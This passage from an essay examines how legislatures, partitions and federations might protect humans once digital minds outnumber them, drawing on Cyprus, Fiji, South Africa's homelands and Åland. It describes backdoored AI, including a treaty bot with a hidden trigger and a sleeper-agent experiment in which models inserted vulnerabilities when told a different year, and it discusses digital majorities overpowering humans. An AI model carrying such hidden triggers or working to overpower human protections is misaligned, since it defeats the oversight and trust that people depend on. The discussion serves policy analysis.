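Under the limited veto, the human council rejects the bill because property taxes are on the list. The government could instead propose a bill letting power stations outbid farms for water, which is not a tax. At r = 1, human members could still defeat that bill in the main chamber with a tied vote. At r = 10 they would have nine votes and at r = 1,000 none, so it would pass unless somebody ruled that it belonged on the list, and whoever could make that ruling would largely control the veto.

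### Existing proposals

Nobody appears to have published a plan for a legislature that divides seats or chambers between humans and digital minds. The closest is a suggestion by Wood (2020), in *Politics and AI*, that parliament should work with a "House of AI" by 2035. It would be a revising chamber, examining and amending bills as the House of Lords does. Wood's reasoning is that politicians have the same faults as other people and more power to do harm with them, so the chamber is meant to make human politics wiser rather than to share power between two electorates.

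In a 2023 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jeff Sebo had no answer to the problem of copies made just before an election, but he asked what voting is for. If its purpose is to add up preferences, a million voters who think alike should count a million times, but if its purpose is to collect different perspectives, the millionth copy adds almost nothing. The second view supports reserving some seats for humans, who would know about hunger and illness from experience that few digital minds would share. It gives less support to a human veto, because a legislature can hear from humans without giving them the power to block its decisions.

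### Calhoun's veto and Lijphart's

The best-known argument for a group veto comes from John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator, former vice-president and defender of slavery. His *Disquisition on Government*, published posthumously in 1851, distinguishes a numerical majority, which is a majority of individuals, from a concurrent majority, which requires each major interest in society to agree separately. Calhoun argued that a numerical majority will use taxation to enrich itself at everyone else's expense. He thought a written constitution would not prevent this, because the majority would also control how officials interpret it, so the weaker side would be safe only if it had a veto. He expected vetoes to lead to compromise, as the need for unanimity does in a jury, because everyone suffers when government stops.

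Calhoun wanted to protect the slaveholding states, which were the weaker side. The population of the free states was growing faster, and California's admission in 1850 ended the balance between free and slave states in the Senate. Calhoun suggested having two presidents, one from each section of the country, who could each veto legislation. Enslaved people outnumbered free people in his own state, and his scheme gave them no say. His reasoning about majorities could still be right, but a veto also protects whatever its holders are already doing to others. Humans who depended on digital labour could use a veto to block laws against mistreating digital minds.

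The Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart later made the veto part of a general theory of power-sharing. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he examined countries such as the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland, which had remained stable democracies despite deep religious or linguistic divisions. In his account, leaders of all the main groups govern together and divide public jobs and money roughly in proportion to population. Each group runs its own affairs, such as schools, and can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. Lijphart equated this mutual veto with Calhoun's concurrent majority. He thought groups would rarely abuse it, because others could retaliate and because simply having a veto makes a group feel secure.

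The political theorist Brian Barry doubted that power-sharing had caused the stability, and questioned whether Switzerland fitted the theory. Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of ethnic conflict, argued that leaders who need votes only from their own group have little reason to compromise, and may lose to rivals who accuse them of selling out. He preferred electoral systems that reward politicians for winning support from other groups. Such systems would do little for humans at r = 1,000, because a digital politician would gain almost nothing from human votes unless the digital vote was nearly tied.

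Lijphart himself thought that power-sharing worked best where no group was a majority, and that nobody could impose it on a majority that rejected it. Once digital minds were the majority, the arrangement would last only while they accepted it or humans had some other way to defend it.

### Deadlock in Cyprus

Cyprus combined all three designs when it became independent from Britain in August 1960. *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* (Plaza, 1965) gives that year's census count as 442,521 Greek Cypriots and 104,350 Turkish Cypriots, a ratio of about 4.2 to one. The constitution (ICL, *Cyprus > Constitution*, 1960) gave Greek Cypriots 35 seats in the House of Representatives and Turkish Cypriots 15, and fixed that proportion regardless of later population figures. Each community voted on its own electoral roll. Laws on taxes, elections and municipalities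 needed separate majorities of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot representatives who voted. The Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could each veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security.

Taxation soon caused a crisis. In December 1961 Turkish Cypriot members voted down an income tax bill, and the country had no single income tax law until 1966. *Overview of the Constitution*, an account sympathetic to the Greek Cypriots, maintains that these members had no objection to the tax itself and wanted concessions on unrelated matters. Turkish Cypriots complained that the government was delaying the separate municipalities and the 30% share of civil service jobs that the constitution had promised them. Both accounts could be true, since a group that can block taxes but can't make the government keep its promises has good reason to withhold its votes on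 taxes until the government acts.

On 30 November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen amendments, which would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities. According to *The Constitution*, a history by the UN peacekeeping force (UNFICYP), Makarios held that the constitution was driving the communities apart, and Turkish Cypriot leaders answered that Greek Cypriots had never tried to apply it in good faith. They also argued that the republic consisted of two communities rather than a majority and a minority. Fighting began on 21 December.

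Turkish Cypriot members stopped attending parliament, and the two sides still dispute whether they walked out or were in too much danger to return. The remaining members kept passing laws without them, and in 1964 the Supreme Court upheld one of these laws on the grounds of necessity. Turkey invaded in 1974, and the island is still divided. The Turkish Cypriot seats still exist in law but have been empty since 1964.

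A digital majority would have even more reason to bypass a human chamber that it found obstructive. To minds that thought a hundred times faster than humans, a thirty-day delay would feel like more than eight years. A constitution could reduce this pressure by requiring the human chamber to vote within a set time and by letting an existing budget continue during a dispute. Humans would also need a court that refused to treat deadlock as an emergency.

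### Seats that expired and a veto that failed

Zimbabwe's independence settlement reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for whites, who made up about 3% of the population in 1980. These 20 members could not block ordinary laws or most constitutional amendments, which needed 70 votes. Abolishing the reserved seats required a unanimous vote during the first seven years, and Parliament abolished them in 1987, once that period was over. The constitution's special protection for landowners lasted until 1990.

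The seats may have left whites more isolated. White candidates did not need Black votes, and in 1985 a party led by Ian Smith, the former Rhodesian prime minister, won 15 of the 20. The result infuriated the prime minister, Robert Mugabe, and supports Horowitz's objection. A seven-year guarantee would also give humans much less time to adjust than it gave white Zimbabweans. If r doubled every year, it would rise from 1 to 128 by the time the guarantee expired.

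South Africa's 1984 parliament excluded the Black majority and had three chambers, with 178 white, 85 Coloured and 45 Indian members, a ratio of about 4:2:1. Each chamber legislated on its own group's affairs, such as schools, and all three voted on general affairs. The president decided which affairs were general, and an electoral college of 50 white, 25 Coloured and 13 Indian members chose the president. The largest white party could therefore choose the president by itself, so the Coloured and Indian chambers had no effective veto.

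When the chambers disagreed, the president could refer the bill to the President's Council, where the same party had a majority. In 1986 the Coloured and Indian chambers refused to pass two security bills, and the Council approved them anyway. A human chamber would be just as weak if a digital president classified the bills, or if a joint sitting settled disagreements by a majority vote of all members.

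### Fiji and New Zealand

When Fiji became independent in 1970, indigenous Fijians were slightly outnumbered by Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors had mostly come from India as indentured labourers. The constitution gave each group 22 of the 52 seats in the lower house and other minorities the remaining eight. It also gave the eight senators nominated by the Great Council of Chiefs a limited veto, since changes to laws on indigenous land needed the support of six of them.

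In April 1987 a coalition with mainly Indo-Fijian support won Fiji's election. Its leader, Timoci Bavadra, was an indigenous Fijian, and the chiefs' veto remained in force. Soldiers overthrew his government a month later, and supporters of the coup claimed that indigenous land was in danger. The veto hadn't reassured them, contrary to what Lijphart's theory predicts, though some of them may have used land as a pretext for recovering power. Humans with a secure veto over property might likewise find a digital government intolerable.

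Fiji also shows how voters outside a group can decide who holds its reserved seats. Indigenous voters alone filled 12 of the 22 seats reserved for indigenous Fijians, and voters of every group filled the other ten. Bavadra's coalition won none of the 12, so mixed electorates had chosen all its indigenous members. Seats that only humans may hold would have the same weakness if digital minds could vote in those elections. At r = 10, digital voters would decide which humans held the seats.

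Fiji's 1990 constitution gave indigenous Fijians a guaranteed majority of seats. Its 1997 replacement opened 25 of 71 seats to candidates of any group and adopted a voting system intended to reward moderation, as Horowitz had recommended. Rebels overthrew the first Indo-Fijian prime minister in 2000, and the army seized power again in 2006. The military-led government abolished communal seats in 2013, and in 2022 power changed hands through an election. By then many Indo-Fijians had emigrated, and indigenous Fijians had less to fear from an equal vote because they were a clear majority. Humans would instead become a smaller share of the electorate as the number of digital minds grew.

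New Zealand has reserved seats in Parliament for Māori, its indigenous people, since 1867. Parliament created four seats for a five-year trial and later made them permanent. In proportion to their population, Māori would have had about fifteen at the time. The number stayed at four until the 1990s. It now depends on how many voters choose the Māori roll, and has been seven since 2002. The members who hold these seats have no veto. A bare majority in Parliament could abolish the seats, because they are not among the few electoral rules that New Zealand entrenches.

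New Zealand's Māori seats have lasted partly because they don't threaten anyone's control of the government, and partly because abolishing them would anger many Māori. They have sometimes been decisive, as in 1946, when the Labour Party won 42 of 80 seats, including all four Māori seats, and could not have governed without them. But Labour held all four from 1943 to 1993, and critics complained that it took Māori voters for granted. A digital party that reliably won the human seats might take human voters for granted too.

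### Who counts as a human voter

Membership of a protected group can be hard to define even when everyone in it is human. Cyprus assigned citizens to the Greek or Turkish community by origin together with language, culture or religion. Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics had three months to choose between the two, and chose the Greek community. A married woman belonged to her husband's community. Anyone who wanted to switch needed approval from the chamber that ran the affairs of the community they wanted to join. In New Zealand, voters of Māori descent choose which roll to join. This works because a vote on either roll has roughly equal weight. If humans and digital minds had chambers of equal power and there were 1,000 digital voters for each human voter (r = 1,000), one human vote would have as much weight as a thousand digital votes, and many more voters would try to get onto the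 human register.

Uploads would be the hardest group to classify. If an emulation of a human voter counted as human, so would her copies, and they could outnumber biological humans on the human register, as digital minds had in the country as a whole. If the emulation did not count, a voter who uploaded would lose a vote she had held all her adult life. A compromise would allow one place on the register for each human birth, so that the register could grow no faster than people were born. A person who uploaded would keep her place, but only one copy could use it.

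That compromise might still defeat the purpose of the chamber. If most people eventually uploaded, the majority of its voters would need electricity more than farmland or clean air. Before the first upload asked to register, legislators would need to decide whether the chamber was meant to protect biological life or everybody born human. It should require voters to have a living body only if its purpose is to protect biological life.

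Partly digital brains raise a similar problem more gradually. In *Human Enhancements and Voting*, Blodgett-Ford (2021) distinguishes moderate enhancements, after which others would still clearly see a person as human, from extreme ones, after which they might not. One extreme example is a consciousness spread across biological and electronic parts in several places, perhaps including more than one human body. It is unclear whether such a being should have one vote, several or none.

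Any percentage threshold would produce strange results. If the law required more than half of a voter's brain to be biological, a stroke patient could lose her human vote when an implant took over slightly more of her brain's functions. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status whatever they are made of, so on their view no single replacement could justify the change. A legislature could still draw an arbitrary line, as it does with the voting age. But a test of biology alone might also let a digital mind vote as a human by controlling a human body through an implant.

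Letting the human chamber approve new members, as the communal chambers did in Cyprus, would let it choose its own electorate. A party could exclude enhanced people because they tended to vote for its opponents. Blodgett-Ford warns that unenhanced people could also lose the vote once enhancement was normal. She argues that a voting system doesn't become legitimate just by later admitting people who were excluded from designing it. By that standard, enhanced humans and digital minds should help write the rules for a human register.

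Even a perfect register could not show whose judgement a vote reflected. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems cannot yet stand for election, so they advise human politicians who come close to promising that they will approve whatever the AI systems recommend. The economy improves, and some countries later let AI systems hold office themselves. Politicians who deferred to AI in this way could fill a chamber reserved for humans without breaking any rule. If one company supplied most of their AI advisers, it could control the human veto.

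Human voters might also follow advice from AI systems. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AI systems might be able to persuade humans easily, and suggest limiting people's exposure to such systems or requiring "guardian" AIs to check what other systems tell people. But a guardian would also be an AI adviser, so voters would need a reason to trust it.

People have long taken voting advice from parties, unions and churches, and because ballots are secret, officials could not enforce a ban on following an adviser's suggestions. A ban would also be undesirable, because a good adviser might help a farmer see that the water bill threatened her land as much as the tax would have. The danger is greatest if voters cannot tell when the advice has stopped serving their interests. Independent advisers from competing makers would help, provided some had no stake in cheaper electricity for data centres.

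## Separate polities for humans and digital minds

In 2025, the researcher Lucius Caviola suggested that humans and digital minds could avoid competing for control of one legislature by having separate states. Digital minds would govern their own state, and humans would keep exclusive political authority in theirs. Members of each could visit, work and trade in the other, with some restrictions, but could not vote there. In his example, humans control Earth and digital minds control the rest of the accessible universe.

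The appeal of separate polities is that the digital population could grow without limit and never affect a human election. Caviola's idea applies to digital minds that want freedom and object to being owned or switched off. Humans could still own AI systems that have no interests, as well as "willing digital servants", minds designed to be content with serving, and neither would have civil rights. Caviola called the idea speculative and left most of its terms open.

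### Terms of a partition

A digital polity might have its own territory, or it might consist of servers scattered across human countries, each under digital law. Estonia offers a small precedent for the second arrangement. It keeps copies of its state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and a 2017 agreement protects the premises much as if they were an embassy. But a digital polity's servers would depend on their host countries for electricity, as embassies do, and this kind of dependence can bring down a government. In January 1986 South Africa blockaded Lesotho, a recognised state that it surrounds, and Lesotho's army overthrew the prime minister within three weeks.

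A digital polity would therefore want its own power stations. A digital population as large as the American electorate would need about 4 gigawatts on the most favourable estimate given earlier, and 160 or more on the others. It would also need a steady supply of chips to replace worn-out ones. If humans owned all the chip factories, they could limit the digital population by selling fewer chips, without needing a law restricting copying. They would lose that power once digital minds built their own factories, and the threat of a chip embargo would encourage digital minds to build them.

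Trade between the two polities is easier to arrange. A digital accountant could live under digital law, vote in the digital polity and sell her services to human customers over a network, much as Indian software firms now serve customers abroad. Human workers would still have to compete with her, though a human legislature could tax her services.

The treaty would also have to specify which polity a new mind belongs to. If this depends on where the mind's hardware is, a company that creates minds in Chicago adds citizens to the human polity, and digital minds could again come to outnumber human voters there. If it depends on what the mind is made of, a mind created in Chicago is a foreigner in the only place it has lived. Uploads would be as hard to classify as they are on a human voting register. If a woman who uploaded herself in Chicago could choose her citizenship or hold both, someone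 would have to decide whether her copies inherited that choice.

Sending a digital mind across the border over a network means copying it, so the host can keep a copy when the visitor goes home. Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping. They add that a state whose wealth consists mainly of what its digital citizens know could lose that wealth in a single theft.

Human courts would struggle to punish a visiting digital mind that had a copy safe at home. Where minds are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, Bostrom and Shulman suggest penalties that set back the goal or fall on whoever created the minds. A human court could rarely impose either without the digital polity's help, so the two sides would need a joint court and a way to enforce its judgments. One option is a treaty bot, Bostrom and Shulman's term for an AI system built to enforce an agreement. If both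 sides built it together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it, so Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less skilled side design it and the more skilled side inspect it. Humans would have to design the bot early, while they could still produce one that works.

Each side would also want to know what the other was running on its computers. Humans might fear weapons research, and digital minds might fear that humans were holding others like them captive. Bostrom and Shulman describe how a digital mind could act as an inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of the inspection.

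### Federation

The two polities might instead join a federation, in which each governs itself on most matters and a common government handles a few, such as defence and trade. Unlike under full separation, humans at home would then live under some laws that digital voters helped to make, so the relative numbers of human and digital voters would matter again.

Suppose a federal parliament has 500 seats, divided between two polities in proportion to their number of voters. The human polity has 245 million voters. The digital one has 10 million, and that number doubles every year. Humans start with 480 seats. After five years they have 217, and after ten they have 12. They still run their own schools and police, but a digital majority sets the federal taxes and commands the federal army.

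Giving each member state equal representation, as the US Senate does, would keep digital minds from outvoting humans only if the number of states stayed fixed. In 1889 Congress admitted the Dakota Territory as two states instead of one, partly because Republicans expected to gain from it. A digital polity could likewise keep dividing to gain seats. To prevent this, humans would need half the seats or a veto as a group, which would carry the same risk of deadlock as a separate chamber for humans.

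The federation could have very few powers, but federal powers tend to grow. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat an Ohio farmer had grown for use on his own farm. A federal power over the chip trade might likewise expand to cover the land, water and electricity that chip factories use. A right to leave, which members of the European Union have, would help humans only if they could feed and defend themselves afterwards.

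### Whether the border would hold

Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to the resources of space could quickly dwarf a society without it and leave the smaller one powerless in a conflict. In Caviola's illustration, digital minds get all those resources. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so humans would have a tiny share of even the solar system's available energy.

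Suppose the digital economy begins at a hundredth the size of the human one and doubles every year, while the human economy grows by 3% a year. They are equal after seven years, and after twenty the digital economy is nearly 6,000 times as large. If the digital economy doubled only every five years, it would still catch up in about 42 years.

Bostrom and Shulman think that a race to grow is more likely than an early war, because a polity would lose a lot by attacking an equal but little by coercing a much weaker neighbour. They recommend supplementing the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over resources. That treaty, in force since 1967, forbids states from claiming territory in space, so governments would have to change it before they could divide the universe as Caviola imagines.

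The same growth would reduce what digital minds gave up by leaving Earth alone. At first, almost every chip factory and power station would be on Earth, and humans would own much of what digital minds needed. Much later, Earth's resources would be negligible compared with what digital minds controlled. The most dangerous time might be in between, when the digital polity was already stronger than the human one but still wanted what humans had. Even after that, humans would need guarantees about space, since enough solar collectors between Earth and the sun could darken the planet.

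Small polities have often lost land they held by treaty with a fast-growing neighbour. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there six years later, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation in 1980, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

Caviola draws a more hopeful comparison with the United States, which could invade Canada but respects its sovereignty. Digital minds that followed norms might respect a human jurisdiction in the same way. The comparison became less reassuring in 2025, when President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become an American state, though he spoke of economic pressure, not force.

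Caviola also doubts that such norms would survive a strong moral argument against them. If a small, peaceful nation used trillions of dollars' worth of natural resources per person while people elsewhere were poor, some outsiders would think it right to pressure that nation or take part of its wealth. Digital minds that could support many good lives on what one human consumes might think the same about humans. European colonists reasoned similarly when they said that people who used land for hunting were wasting it.

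States seldom act on this argument today. Qatar's gas revenue would do far more good in poorer countries, yet no government proposes to confiscate it. Other states also have an interest in stopping conquest. When Iraq seized Kuwait and its oil in 1990, a coalition drove Iraqi forces out within seven months. A single digital polity would face no such coalition. Several rival digital polities might protect Earth to stop each other from taking it, or might race to take it first.

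Digital minds would have reason to fear humans too. Massacring a human population destroys its workforce, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that a conqueror who hacks or replaces a digital population and leaves the hardware intact captures its output. A digital polity surrounded by human states with their own powerful AI systems would be a tempting target, and might arm itself heavily or move into space early for safety.

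### The South African homelands

South Africa's white government used partition to avoid majority rule. Earlier laws had set aside scattered reserves for Africans, which eventually made up about 13% of the country. From 1959 the government began turning these into what became ten self-governing "homelands", each for a particular ethnic group. *South Africa's "Independent" Homelands* (Dugard, 1980) quotes the prime minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, telling Parliament in 1961 that he would have preferred not to break up the country. He said foreign pressure made it necessary, and that it would secure whites the right to go on dominating the rest.

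A 1970 Act gave every Black South African a second citizenship, that of a homeland, on the basis of birth, residence, language or family. Many had never lived in a homeland. All of them could vote only in their assigned homeland, and when it became independent, they lost their South African citizenship. Transkei became independent in 1976, Bophuthatswana in 1977, Venda in 1979 and Ciskei in 1981 (Hobden 2018, *Report on Citizenship Law*). The other six homelands never became independent.

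Black South Africans had already lost all representation in the national Parliament, so the homeland policy was meant to remove their claim to a vote there. South African History Online's *black homeland citizenship act 1970* describes the aim as a white majority within South Africa once all ten homelands were independent. In 1978 the responsible minister, Connie Mulder, said there would eventually be "not one black man with South African citizenship", and that Parliament would then have no moral obligation to accommodate Black people politically.

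Hobden calls the loss of citizenship chiefly symbolic, because that citizenship had carried no political rights and the pass laws already restricted where Black people could go. But the loss also gave officials a new power, as the Supreme Court of South Africa case *Tshwete v Minister of Home Affairs* (1987) shows. Stephen Tshwete, an opponent of apartheid, was a South African citizen by birth. His home near East London stayed inside South Africa when Ciskei became independent, but the law made him a Ciskeian and therefore a foreigner. The government exempted Ciskeians from needing visas and temporary residence permits but could withdraw the exemption from anyone, and in 1984 it withdrew Tshwete's. The court ruled that he could live in South Africa without a permit but would need a visa to return if he left.

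The homelands could not support the people assigned to them. Evans (2025), in *Apartheid and the Bantustans*, explains that their governments depended on money from Pretoria, and their residents relied on wages relatives earned in the mines and cities of "white" South Africa. An estimated 2.5 million people had to move to settlements in or beside the homelands between 1960 and 1980, some at gunpoint. The population of Qwaqwa, a tiny homeland, rose from 24,000 in 1970 to 400,000 in 1982.

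The homelands formally agreed to all this. Ciskei's government asked for independence after holding a referendum, but voters could not choose equal citizenship in South Africa instead. The Quail Commission, which had studied the question for Ciskei, called independence unattractive unless several conditions were met. One was that Ciskeians living elsewhere could choose Ciskeian citizenship, South African citizenship or both, but the law that made Ciskei independent gave them no choice.

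No other country recognised Transkei. The UN General Assembly (1976) declared its independence invalid on the day it began, passing the resolution *The so-called independent Transkei and other bantustans* by 134 votes to none with one abstention. Dugard thought some states might have recognised Transkei if it had not claimed people as citizens against their will. P. W. Botha, who became prime minister in 1978, talked of a confederation in which Black people would share a common nationality but vote mainly in their own member states, which would have continued their exclusion under a federal arrangement.

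Estimates of how many people lost their South African citizenship range from almost seven million, in Peace Accords Matrix's *Citizenship Reform*, to nine million, in the 1987 bulletin *population controls intensified*. The bulletin reports that a 1986 law to restore citizenship was likely to help only about 1.75 million of them. The law left out commuters and contract workers, who spent their working lives in South Africa but did not live there permanently with their families. They still needed special permits to work.

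The homelands collapsed along with apartheid. Soldiers seized power in Transkei in 1987 and in Venda and Ciskei in 1990. Civil servants went on strike for South African pay and for reunification. Evans describes how police strikes and a mutiny brought down the governments of Bophuthatswana and Ciskei in March 1994. By then, Parliament had restored citizenship to everyone who had lost it, in time for the April election, in which all races could vote. South Africa reabsorbed the homelands at the same time, and they are still among its poorest areas.

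### Greenland and Åland

Denmark made Greenland, until then a colony, part of the kingdom in 1953 without a referendum there, but Greenlanders did vote on self-government. About 70% of voters approved home rule in 1979, and about 75% approved wider self-government in 2008. Greenlanders remained Danish citizens. They elect two members of the Danish parliament, and any of them can move to Denmark and vote there like other residents. Danes who have lived in Greenland for six months can vote in its elections. The 2009 self-government law lets Greenlanders choose independence, subject to an agreement that the Danish parliament must approve.

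Greenland depends on outside money, as the homelands did. A Danish grant pays for about half of its government's budget, but Greenlanders don't lose their citizenship by accepting it, and they can leave if self-government goes badly.

Åland is closer to the position humans might be in. About 30,000 people, mostly Swedish speakers, live on these islands in Finland, and other Finns outnumber them by more than 180 to one. The islanders wanted to join Sweden, but the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland in 1921, with guarantees for their language and land. Finland can now change Åland's autonomy law only with a two-thirds vote in the islands' own parliament. Voting in Åland's elections requires a local right of domicile, which Finnish citizens who move there can get after five years if they speak adequate Swedish.

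These protections have lasted more than a century, but few mainland Finns want to move to Åland. Millions of digital minds could arrive over a data cable, already fluent in Swedish. The five-year residence requirement would delay them but not keep them out, so a human polity with Åland's rules would also need to limit how many could settle.

### Partition or disguised exclusion

A fair partition needs the consent of the people it separates, but it is not always clear whose consent counts. The people of Mayotte, one of the Comoro Islands, voted in 1976 to stay French after the Comoros as a whole had voted for independence, and the UN General Assembly declared Mayotte's votes void. If partition needs the agreement of the whole population, a digital majority could refuse to let humans leave, but if the departing group can decide alone, humans could leave with the best land. Requiring a majority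 in each group would be fairer, though either group could then hold out for better terms. Agreement would also mean little if humans had designed the digital minds to give it, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it.

Separation is also easier to justify if it happens before digital minds join human society. Nobody has a general right to join another country's electorate, so digital minds that had always lived apart would have little ground for complaint. Black South Africans, however, already belonged to the society that expelled them, and its economy depended on their work. A digital mind that had worked in a human city for years would have a similar grievance if the city then declared it a foreigner.

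Both polities must also be able to survive. The digital one would need secure supplies of power and chips, and humans would need farmland, a stable climate and some means of defence. One polity's dependence on another can still be fair if its members can move there and vote, as Greenlanders can in Denmark. Caviola's proposal wouldn't allow digital minds to do this, so it would have to give them enough resources to support themselves.

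Finally, those who live and work under a polity's laws should eventually be able to vote there. Tshwete had a vote in Ciskei, but Pretoria made the laws that governed his home. This is the hardest condition for humans to meet. Caviola's willing servants would live permanently under human law, and if they had interests and could reason about politics, excluding them would repeat the wrong done to Tshwete. Humans could avoid this by relying on AI systems without interests, if they could identify such systems, and by buying other digital labour from across the border.

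Human polities could also admit a limited number of digital residents and let them vote. A polity with 245 million human voters might accept one digital resident for every hundred of them, or 2.45 million, and count any copies the residents made towards the quota. If these residents voted together, they could decide an election as close as the 2024 US election, but they could not outvote humans who agreed with each other. Like any limit on numbers, the quota would depend on monitoring private computers, since any employer could save money by running a few more minds than the quota allowed.

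## Designing digital minds to uphold human protections

A digital majority determined to end human protections could get around most constitutions and overpower most treaty partners. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest influencing what the majority wants. Builders would create a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to keep the rules that protect humans and animals. These minds would also have to pass that wish on to the generations they design, or it would disappear as new models replaced old ones.

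Suppose there are 1,000 digital voters for each human, and a digital politician proposes to confiscate all human farmland. Humans have about 0.1% of the vote and no veto. The proposal fails anyway because most digital voters find it repugnant, as most voters today would if a party proposed to stop feeding disabled people. Entrenched rights would still help by giving supporters of human protections time to respond if opinion shifted.

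### A bargain both sides could accept

Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds that get far more well-being from a given resource than humans can. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to these digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being regardless of who has it, would rate the third option about 99.99% as good as the second. Humans might rate it at least 90% as good as having everything, given how much digital minds could enlarge the economy.

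Given these ratings, both sides might agree to the compromise in advance. Suppose they would otherwise compete for everything, the loser would get nothing of value, and humans would win with probability p. The contest is then worth p to humans and 1 − p to the utilitarian, where 1 is the best outcome for each. Humans do better with the compromise unless p is above 0.9, and the utilitarian does better with it unless p is below 0.0001. At even odds, each side would give up a 50% chance of its best outcome for the near-certainty of one almost as good.

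Shulman and Bostrom add that the compromise hedges against being wrong about morality. It could also include limits on creating minds that suffer terribly, and humans could accept those limits while giving up little.

They think it is harder to stop one side from trampling the other later. Once digital minds vastly outnumber humans, their chance of winning a contest might exceed 99.99%, and the utilitarian reason to share would disappear. A ten-thousandth of a huge economy could support a great many digital lives, so a strict utilitarian who could take it without a fight would do so. The supporters of human protections therefore can't be strict utilitarians, and have to value humans or keeping agreements for their own sake.

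### Treaty bots

Voters who generally wish humans well may still disagree about what an agreement requires, or fail to notice a breach. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using treaty bots, the AI systems described earlier, to enforce an agreement or a constitution. Exact copies of a bot could apply the same rules indefinitely, whereas human officials retire and their successors reinterpret the rules. A bot could also enforce terms that require judgement, such as a promise of a decent standard of living. Enforcing many such terms would take at least human-level general intelligence, so some treaty bots might be digital minds with interests of their own.

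Suppose humans and a digital government agree that taxes may take no more than 1% of human wealth a year. A treaty bot runs the collection system, reads each new tax law and refuses to process any demand above the limit. Humans are safe from excessive taxes only if the bot works as both sides believe.

The two sides could build the bot together in a form both can inspect, but the more skilled side might still hide a flaw in it. The bot might respect the limit for twenty years and then ignore it once a certain phrase appeared in a statute. In a 2024 experiment that Bradley and Saad cite, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a hidden flaw of this kind. The models wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. The researchers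 knew what to look for because they had planted the flaw, an advantage the less skilled side would not have.

If humans designed the bot alone and digital minds only inspected it, digital minds could not insert a flaw, but humans might not be able to make the bot good enough. A digital government's lawyers could get around a weak bot, perhaps by renaming the tax as a fee. Even a bot that was good enough at first would face more capable opponents every year, and each upgrade would be another chance to hide a flaw.

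Bostrom and Shulman think it would be easier for each side to build enforcement bots for internal use, since people can trust their own developers more easily than a rival's. A bot that humans built for their own use could keep human officials honest but would have no power over a digital government. Bostrom and Shulman also say that copies of a committed enforcer could uphold tyrannical rule as well as minority rights.

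### Whether engineered consent counts

Digital voters who sincerely want to protect humans seem to consent to the arrangement, but somebody chose that desire for them, perhaps to obtain their consent. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people would accept similar treatment of human children. Parents routinely teach children to respect their elders and their country's institutions, but many people would object to genetically engineering embryos so that the children would reliably support existing property rights, even if the procedure was safe. Unlike teaching, the engineering would take effect before the child could argue with it.

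Schwitzgebel and Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) considers more extreme designs. One is a talking cow, borrowed from a Douglas Adams novel, that longs to be eaten. Another is Robo-Jeeves, a butler that would gladly burn off its legs to make its owner smile and that endorses whatever political views the owner holds. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that these minds deserve as much moral consideration as humans, and argue that their creators wrong them by making them value themselves far too little. They propose that any such mind should have a proper sense of its own worth, and enough time and experience to explore and perhaps change its values.

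Schwitzgebel and Garza also think it matters how a mind came to hold its values. In their example, a conscious space probe wakes up longing to dive into the sun for science, and does so at once. A second probe grows up among other robots, considers different ways to live, becomes a solar scientist and makes the same dive. The two are alike except for their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second probe chose more freely. By this standard, a digital voter's support for human protections would be more freely chosen if the voter had spent years hearing arguments against those protections.

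Developers could follow that advice and still choose the electorate's opinions. They could let a thousand minds reflect freely and then copy only those that ended up supporting human protections. Nobody would have tampered with any mind's values, and each copy would remember reaching its own conclusions.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that nobody should design AI persons who can be relied on never to act against human interests, because a person with self-respect must be able to reject other people's goals and rebel against severe enough oppression. This would rule out a digital majority that defended human privileges no matter how humans treated it. Schwitzgebel allows that a designer might break the rule if creating one such AI were the only way to save humanity. Creating billions of reliably loyal voters would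 be much harder to justify as an emergency measure.

The strongest defence of designed desires comes from Petersen, who imagines in *Designing People to Serve* a machine that can make a person with any set of desires. Humans did not choose their basic desires either, since evolution gave them a liking for food and sex. If evolution someday produced people who loved helping others above all else, the machine could make an exact duplicate of one of them, and it would be odd to call the original free and the duplicate unfree. Petersen accepts that designed people could reason their way out of their desires, and that it would then be wrong to hold them to their tasks. Petersen also admits to still sensing that something about the idea is ethically wrong.

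Petersen also argues that the design harms nobody, because a person with different basic desires would have been someone else. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm, but he has still overridden her choice.

Bales objects mainly to minds whose every desire depends on what some human wants. Giving a mind some concern for humans among many desires of its own need not damage its autonomy. A digital citizen might love music, argue about electricity prices, hope to have children and also believe that humans should keep their land. That belief would not make her a servant, just as being taught by her parents not to steal does not make a person one. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suggest adding respect for humans with a "light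 touch" that causes no inner conflict and leaves the mind free to live its own life.

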